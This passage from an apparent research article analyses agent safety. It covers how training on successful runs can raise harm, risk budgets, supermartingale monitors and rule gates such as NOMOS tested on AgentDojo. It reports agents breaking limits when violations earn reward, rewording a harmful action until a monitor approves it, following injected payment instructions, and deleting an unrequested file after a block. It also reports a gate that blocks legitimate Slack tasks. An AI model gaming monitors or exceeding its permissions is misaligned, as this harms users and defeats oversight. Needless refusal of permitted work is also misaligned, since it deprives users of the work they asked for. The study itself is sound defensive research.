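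Abandoning tasks probably reduces completion by more than the helpfulness scores suggest. Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, which would be surprising if the score measured only completion. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that ToolEmu's original helpfulness score essentially measures whether the agent completed the task safely, so an agent that avoids a dangerous mistake can gain on both helpfulness and safety. Stopping can also be unsafe. One ToolEmu task is to send firefighters to a burning building, and Plaut notes that refusing could be among the least safe responses.

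### Training on successful runs

Developers often train an agent by generating many runs, keeping the successful ones and teaching the model to imitate them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this a standard method for agents. *Marathoner* (2026), for example, used 40,820 runs by another model, Kimi K3, that had each passed every automated test of the result.

If success and harm are positively dependent, training an agent to imitate only successful runs can unintentionally raise the harm rate. In the credentials example, the agent loads the credentials in 40% of runs, but those runs make up 54.5% of the successes. An agent trained to imitate those successes will therefore load the credentials 54.5% of the time. Repeating the procedure with the new agent's successes raises the figure again.

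| Training | Loads credentials | Success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 66.0% | 14.6% |
| One round | 54.5% | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Two rounds | 68.4% | 77.3% | 23.5% |

The harm rate after one round equals P(H given S) for the original agent. The harm rate therefore rises by the covariance of success and harm divided by P(S), which is 0.030/0.66, or about 0.045. If L/V is above 1.27, each round makes the agent worse for its user even though its success rate improves.

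This calculation assumes that the new agent copies the frequency of each choice exactly, that only the decision to load the credentials changes, and that the tasks and later hazards stay the same. It also assumes that success and harm are independent once we know whether the agent has the credentials.

After harmful runs are removed from the training data, imitating the remaining successes still raises the harm rate, to 16.1%, because runs with the credentials make up 44.9% of these safe successes. This filter removes the runs in which the credentials led to harm but keeps those in which the agent took the same risk and happened to cause no harm. Filtering on the risky action itself would avoid this. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) does something similar by excluding runs that manipulate internal state without authorisation or bypass the prescribed interfaces,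 even if they succeed.

### Does success-only training raise harm in practice?

The closest test is in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), which trained the small model Qwen3-8B on its own successful runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks. On new tasks, this training lowered the share of runs with a violation from 37.2% to 30.8% and barely changed the success rate.

The fall is consistent with the covariance formula if successful runs contained violations less often than failed ones, as seems likely. Only 71 of the 570 successful training runs (12%) contained a violation, though that figure isn't directly comparable with 37.2% because some training runs didn't include an attack. Removing those 71 runs made little further difference, and the average violation rate was 28.8%. Training the agent to prefer compliant successful runs to runs with violations lowered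 the rate much further, to 10.3%. Part of that improvement came from the agent avoiding certain tools altogether, and it stopped completing any of the travel tasks that required it to change something.

Training can have the opposite effect when breaking a rule increases the reward. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that an agent could complete within the rules, but in which some violations earned more reward than any permitted strategy. In one task, the agent could do more work by exceeding its limit on external requests. Shen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. One version received reward only for the task, and another also received a penalty for any violation. Each column covers 48 attempts.

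| Result under a limited allowance | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Amount of work done (score) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

All three versions met the task's minimum goal in every attempt, so selecting only the runs that met it would have kept them all and left the violation rate unchanged. The violations increased because the reward also measured how much work the agent did. They became common even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking. After 128 updates on that mixture, 97.9% of test runs with a limited allowance contained a profitable violation.

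Shen also shows that the penalty makes a permitted strategy the best one only if it exceeds the reward gap between the best violation and the best permitted strategy. In the credentials example, the penalty would apply only when harm occurred, so it would have to exceed 0.40V/0.315, or about 1.27V, which is also the break-even cost of harm.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) also found that a penalty can greatly reduce violations. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, agents trained only on outcomes averaged 3.71 violations per run and had a success rate of 12.2%. Agents that also received penalties for destructive commands averaged 0.66 violations and had a success rate of 9.7%. The difference in success rates is within the variation between training runs. The comparison doesn't show whether outcome-only training raised violations above their original level. In a separate test, penalties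 without any reward for success reduced task success to zero.

Other studies measure whether training for ordinary tasks makes agents more willing to carry out harmful requests. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless demonstrations of web tasks. The model's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%, and the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose from 23.8% to 61.9%. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* found a similar effect without retraining the models, by repeatedly revising agents' written instructions and selecting the revisions by success on harmless tasks. Success rose by 9.6 percentage points, and unsafe actions in response to harmful requests rose by 4.9 points. These results show that selecting for success can have harmful side effects, but they don't test the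 covariance formula, because success and harm were measured on different requests.

A memory of past successes may mislead an agent in the same way. Shao, Ren and colleagues (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025) gave leading models invented records of earlier cases and the feedback each had received. In more than 60% of 40 test cases, the models chose actions that had earned good feedback but were against the interests of the user or the business, such as offering refunds that nobody had requested.

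Earlier safety training can limit the damage from later training for helpfulness alone. Plaut trained four models for safety and then for helpfulness, using a helpfulness score with the references to safety removed. On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after the helpfulness training. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

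## Which per-step rules do limit the risk of a whole run?

Two kinds of per-step rule limit the risk of a whole run. One divides a fixed risk budget among the steps, and the other forecasts the harm the rest of the run will cause before approving each step. Neither requires the steps to be independent, but both depend on accurate estimates. They can also make the agent less likely to succeed, because an action that leads to harm in some runs may be necessary for success in others.

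### The risk budget

Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the hazard of step t is at most e_t. The risk of the run is then at most the sum of these allowances:

P(H) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N.

To prove this, let A_t be the event that the first harm of the run occurs at step t. For A_t to occur, the run must reach step t without harm, and step t must then cause some. Given any harmless history, the chance of harm at step t is at most e_t, so

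P(A_t) ≤ e_t × P(no harm before step t) ≤ e_t.

A run has at most one first harm, so P(H) is the sum of the P(A_t), which is at most the sum of the e_t.

The proof doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because the hazard already takes the history into account. If the allowances are fixed in advance, the same reasoning gives the slightly tighter limit 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_N). For ten allowances of 0.5%, this limit is 4.9%, compared with 5% from adding them.

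The allowances can also vary with the history, as long as their total never exceeds the budget in any run. A monitor can subtract the hazard of each approved step from the budget and refuse any step whose hazard exceeds what is left.

The rule covers a harmful combination of actions if the harm is counted at the step that completes the combination. In the earlier data leak, the final email has a hazard close to 1 given the history, so the monitor refuses it. In the split payment, the hazard is at the second transfer. Harm by omission is counted at the step where the agent stops, so the monitor must check that step too. The rule doesn't cover a violation that arises only from two runs taken together, unless the history includes both.

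### A 5% budget for the credentials example

Dividing a 5% budget equally over the ten steps after the credentials decision gives each step a limit of 0.5%. The monitor therefore refuses steps with the credentials, which have a hazard of 4% each, and allows steps without them, which have a hazard of 0.2% each. This leaves a path with a 50% chance of success and a 2.0% risk of harm.

Like the 1% check described earlier, this allowance doesn't stop the agent from loading the credentials. If the agent loads them and then can't return to the ordinary method, the run fails.

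A monitor that forecasts harm over the whole run avoids this problem. The recursion for harm gives a risk of 33.5% after the agent loads the credentials, so a monitor with a 5% limit blocks that step when the agent can still use the other method.

| Rule | Success | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, or a 5% check on each single step | 66.0% | 14.6% |
| 0.5% allowance per step, agent stuck after loading | 30.0% | 1.2% |
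| 5% limit on the forecast for the run | 50.0% | 2.0% |

The middle row applies if the agent still loads the credentials in 40% of runs and all of those runs fail harmlessly. An agent that can put the credentials aside gets the results in the last row.

Dividing the risk budget equally among steps also makes the limit on each step stricter as runs get longer. Wang and Gros (2021) calculate in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* that keeping a whole mission 95% safe this way requires each step to be 99.5% safe over ten steps and 99.95% safe over a hundred. In the credentials example, a 5% budget covers only 25 ordinary steps.

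Per-step limits on the probability of being in an unsafe state waste more of the allowed risk than a budget for first harms, because they include every unsafe step. A vehicle that leaves the road for ten steps counts ten times instead of once.

### Why a forecast can limit the risk

A correct forecast stays the same on average as the run unfolds, by the law of total expectation. The possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to the present one. In the credentials example, the initial forecast is 14.6%. It rises to 33.5% if the agent loads the credentials, which has probability 0.4, and falls to 2.0% if it doesn't. The weighted average is 0.4 × 33.5% + 0.6 × 2.0%, which is again 14.6%.

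If a monitor approves the first step because the forecast risk of harm over the whole run is below 5%, and the agent then behaves as the forecast assumed, the risk of the run is below 5%. Stopping the run later because the forecast has risen can only lower that risk, provided that stopping causes no harm.

The guarantee can fail if the agent changes its plan. Suppose an agent with the credentials plans to take one privileged step and then stop. The forecast is 4%, so the monitor approves. After the step, the agent decides to take one more, and the forecast is again 4%. Ten such steps carry a combined risk of 33.5%, although no forecast exceeded the 5% limit.

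Wang and Gros prevent this by requiring each new plan to keep at least a fraction γ of the old plan's probability of staying safe from the current state. If the first plan is safe with probability S₀, the whole run is safe with probability at least S₀ times the product of the γ values for all later changes. In the example, the old plan was to stop, which is certain to be safe, and the new plan is 96% safe, so with γ set to 0.99 the monitor blocks the second privileged step.

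The agent has to compare a new plan with its old plan from the current state, not with the original limit. Bad luck can put a run in a state from which no plan is 95% safe, but the agent can always satisfy Wang and Gros's condition by keeping its old plan.

In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) develop a similar rule for machines that must react quickly. They calculate the long-term probability of safety in advance, and the controller chooses each action so that this probability stays high enough.

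The paper also distinguishes a forecast under the current controller from one under the best available controller. The best available controller could load the credentials and never use them, so its forecast would show no risk and the monitor would approve. Only a forecast of what the agent will actually do gives the 33.5% risk. The paper defines matching probabilities for reaching a target, so a monitor could in principle also keep the chance of success above a minimum.

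### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

The forecast doesn't have to be exact. It can be a cautious overestimate, as long as its expected next value, given the history, is never higher than its present value. A quantity with this property is a supermartingale. For a supermartingale V that is never negative, Ville's inequality states that

P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V₀ / λ,

where V₀ is the starting value. To see why, stop the process when V first reaches λ. The average value at that point is at most V₀. If V reached λ with a probability above V₀/λ, the average would be higher than V₀, which is impossible.

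A forecast of harm equals 1 once harm has occurred, so setting λ to 1 gives P(H) ≤ V₀. Setting λ lower limits how often a monitor will record a forecast of λ or more. In the credentials example, the chance that the forecast ever reaches 33.5% is at most 0.146/0.335, or about 44%. The actual chance is 41%, because 40% of runs load the credentials and another 1.2% cause harm without them.

*Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) attributes the inequality to Ville (1939). Harold Kushner brought this reasoning into control theory, notably in his 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*. His *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability* (1974) compares a supermartingale to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game and emphasises that a condition on single steps gives a result about the whole path. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier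 Certificates* (2004) turned the idea into a computational method. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that proves an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, use a version that covers both of the rules above. Let B be a non-negative function of the state that is at least B₀ in every unsafe state. If the expected value of B rises by at most c_t at step t, then

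P(H) ≤ (B at the start + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / B₀.

Suppose B is 1 if harm has occurred and 0 otherwise. Then B starts at zero, its expected rise at each step is the hazard, and the formula becomes the risk budget. If B is instead a correct forecast of harm, every c_t is zero and the limit on the risk is the initial forecast.

The formula also allows a mixture of the two. A monitor could start with a forecast of 2% and let the agent's choices raise it by an average of up to 0.3 percentage points at each of ten steps, and the risk of the run would still be at most 5%.

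### Contracts between layers

Designers can also divide a risk limit among the parts of a safety system. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three layers. Under its contract, each layer guarantees a property with a certain probability if a stated assumption holds. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

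In their example, a robot visits residents of a care home. The user layer checks that the plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. The operational layer checks that current conditions are suitable, for instance that no medical procedure is under way in a room. The functional layer controls the robot's movements to prevent collisions and excessive force.

In the credentials example, a contract might guarantee a risk of at most 2% over ten steps if the agent has only limited access. This guarantee no longer applies once the agent loads the credentials, so another layer must guarantee that the agent doesn't load them.

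If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, the probability that all of them hold is at least

p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

This is the union bound applied to layers. For three layers that are each 99% reliable, it gives a lower bound of 97%. Bensalem and colleagues also use the chain rule to calculate the exact probability as p_U times the probability that the operational guarantee holds given the user guarantee, times the probability that the functional guarantee holds given both. Neither calculation assumes independence.

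Another of their formulas is wrong. They add the probability that each pair of layers fails together to the lower limit above, and present the result as a better lower limit. It is actually an upper limit, because it leaves out the case in which all three layers fail at once. Suppose all three use the same language model and only ever fail together, in 5% of runs. The formula then gives 0.85 + 0.15, a 100% probability of safety, when the true probability is 95%. The error matters because Bensalem and colleagues warn that a shared model can make several layers fail together.

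They present an argument and a design but no experiment. They acknowledge that the contracts do not cover task success, so a layer that blocked every action could meet its guarantee.

### Limits on the number of steps

The operational layer in this design also sets the longest time the agent may work before a checkpoint. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* proposes basing regulation on such a limit. An agent could take T steps in a row without human involvement once there was enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 steps from any normal starting state carried very low risk. The developer would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for shorter sequences. Steps with little effect outside the agent, such as internal reasoning, need not count toward the limit.

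The proposal's main attraction is that a regulator doesn't need to observe the state of the world, which is rarely known in full. But the number of steps is a poor measure of risk when the risk depends on that state. In the credentials example, a 5% limit on harm allows 25 steps without the credentials but only one with them.

Evidence about shorter sequences may also leave out the step that makes a longer one dangerous. In the SafetyDrift matrix, an agent at the safe level has no chance of a violation at the next step but a 5.1% chance within two steps. Testing every sequence quickly becomes impossible, since 20 possible actions give 3.2 million sequences of five steps.

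A limit on autonomous steps restricts the risk between checkpoints. It restricts the risk of the whole run only if the total number of steps is also limited or the checkpoints make later steps safer. Five periods of ten ordinary steps carry a total risk of 9.5% if the person at each checkpoint simply tells the agent to continue. The paper leaves open how to make agents stop at the limit and how to count the actions of several agents that happen to work together.

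### Are the estimates good enough?

The risk budget can work even if some individual hazard estimates are wrong. The limit holds on average over many runs if the steps approved at each point in the run have an average hazard no higher than the allowance. A judge that sees the history, such as StepGuard, could supply the estimates if its scores were calibrated, meaning that about 0.5% of the steps scored at 0.5% caused harm.

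Showing this takes a lot of data. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 600 independent harmless steps to show with 95% confidence that a hazard is below 0.5%. If the same 5% budget has to cover a hundred steps, the tester needs about 6,000 such steps. The tester also needs separate evidence for each kind of step that might have a different hazard.

Incomplete records weaken the guarantee but don't always invalidate it. Suppose a monitor has a 20% budget for ten steps, or 2% per step, and can't see whether the agent has the credentials. It correctly estimates the average hazard at each step, which is at most 1.72%, so it approves every step. The overall risk is 14.6%, within the budget, but the risk for runs with the credentials is 33.5%. The guarantee fails if a new version of the agent loads the credentials in 60% of runs, which raises the overall risk to the 20.9% found earlier.

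A forecast also has to be right about the agent's later behaviour. If the monitor assumes that the agent will use the credentials for one step, but the agent uses them for ten, the monitor forecasts a 4% risk instead of 33.5%. Bensalem and colleagues explain that standard statistical guarantees don't apply directly to an agent's steps, because each step depends on earlier ones. Some existing methods allow for this dependence, but none yet handles all the features of their design.

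An agent that searches for steps the monitor will approve can make calibrated estimates useless. Suppose 10% of ordinary proposals are harmful, and the monitor approves every safe proposal and 2% of the harmful ones. Only about 0.2% of approved steps are then harmful. Now suppose an agent keeps rewording one harmful action, and each version independently has a 2% chance of passing. The agent has a 64% chance of getting the action approved within 50 attempts, and the approved step is certain to be harmful. The monitor's scores were accurate for ordinary proposals but not for proposals selected because they pass. Ending the run after three refusals would reduce the chance of approval to 5.9%.

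### NOMOS: rules compiled from a written policy

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a gate that in effect sets a risk budget of zero for the violations it can recognise. A language model first translates a company's written policy into rules, using a fixed list of conditions. A program then looks for rules that can't work. For example, one instruction was to identify the customer first, and the model turned it into a rule that blocked the tools for doing so.

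While the agent works, the gate allows or blocks each call without using a language model. It relies on facts from tool results and the user's messages and ignores the agent's claims, so an agent can't get a payment approved by claiming that the user agreed to it.

The researchers tested NOMOS on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, using agents based on Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3. They used a separate set of handwritten rules to identify violations.

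| Agent and setting | Changes that broke a rule, without → with gate | Success, without → with gate | Safe success, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, airline | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% | 32.4% → 47.6% |
| Gemma, retail | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% | 41.0% → 47.8% |
| Llama, airline | 86.9% → 7.1% | 22.8% → 46.8% | 18.4% → 46.8% |

The table gives violation rates per change, but the published counts also give an upper limit on the share of runs with a violation. With the gate, Gemma made 3 violations in 250 airline runs and 40 in 456 retail runs, so at most 1.2% of airline runs and 8.8% of retail runs contained a violation. About half of the remaining retail violations were of two policy clauses for which the gate had no rule.

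The gate improved airline success because many airline violations were also failures. If an agent cancels a booking that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, the final database is wrong and the run fails. Blocking the cancellation gives the agent a chance to finish correctly. For Gemma, the increase in success on a single attempt could be due to chance, but the estimated rate of success on all three of three attempts rose significantly, from 23.0% to 37.0%.

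Some airline tasks also reward an agent for changing nothing. With the gate, Llama succeeded in 117 of its 250 runs but made only 28 changes in total, so at least 89 of the successful runs involved no change. The airline results show that a gate can help an agent refuse an improper request, but they are weaker evidence that it helps with tasks that require the agent to act.

In retail, the gate had no significant effect on overall success. The rise in safe success depends on how the policy is read. If the policy lets a customer's single "yes" cover several changes, safe success was already 47.1% without the gate, and the gate made almost no difference.

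### When legitimate work looks like an attack

The same method reduced task completion much more in AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote one for each of its four settings. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, and how often the Gemma agent completed the user's task when there was no attack.

| Setting | Successful attacks, without → with gate | Tasks completed without an attack, without → with gate |
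|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses in travel and banking could be due to chance, but the 76-point loss in Slack, a workplace messaging service, could not. The gate generally refuses to send anything to a person, channel or web address that the user didn't name. A Slack user may ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted, without giving its address. The gate can't distinguish fetching that article from following a link planted by an attacker. In banking, users usually name the person to be paid or have paid them before, so the rule seldom blocks legitimate work.

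At first, the recipient check in the Slack rules didn't work for several tools, and attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases. Correcting it stopped all 15 attacks but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

The agent can do harm even where the table shows a zero. In 8 of 288 banking cases, the agent responded to an injected instruction by paying someone the user had paid before. The gate allowed this, and AgentDojo didn't count it as a successful attack. In one workspace run, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1 instead, which the gate allowed because the number 1 appeared in the user's message as a list number.

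### Cost and the sign of the dependence

The airline and Slack results correspond to different parts of the covariance formula for success and harm. In the airline tasks, a violation often spoils the result, which makes the dependence more negative. Blocking it removes an action that would probably have led to failure anyway. In Slack, using an address found in a message makes success more likely but also gives an attacker an opportunity, as loading the credentials does. This makes the dependence more positive, and a rule that blocks the action reduces both harm and success.

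The sign of the overall dependence between success and harm still doesn't reliably predict how much a rule will reduce task success, as SABench's confirmation trial showed. For NOMOS, the sign is uncertain because the published results don't give the number of failed runs that contained a violation. Without the gate, 17 of Gemma's 98 successful airline runs and 52 of its 239 successful retail runs contained one.

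The loss from blocking an action depends more directly on how much that action raises the chance of success over the best permitted alternative. In the credentials example, the difference is 40 percentage points. It is zero when a permitted method works equally well and the agent can find it, and negative when the blocked action would have spoiled the task.
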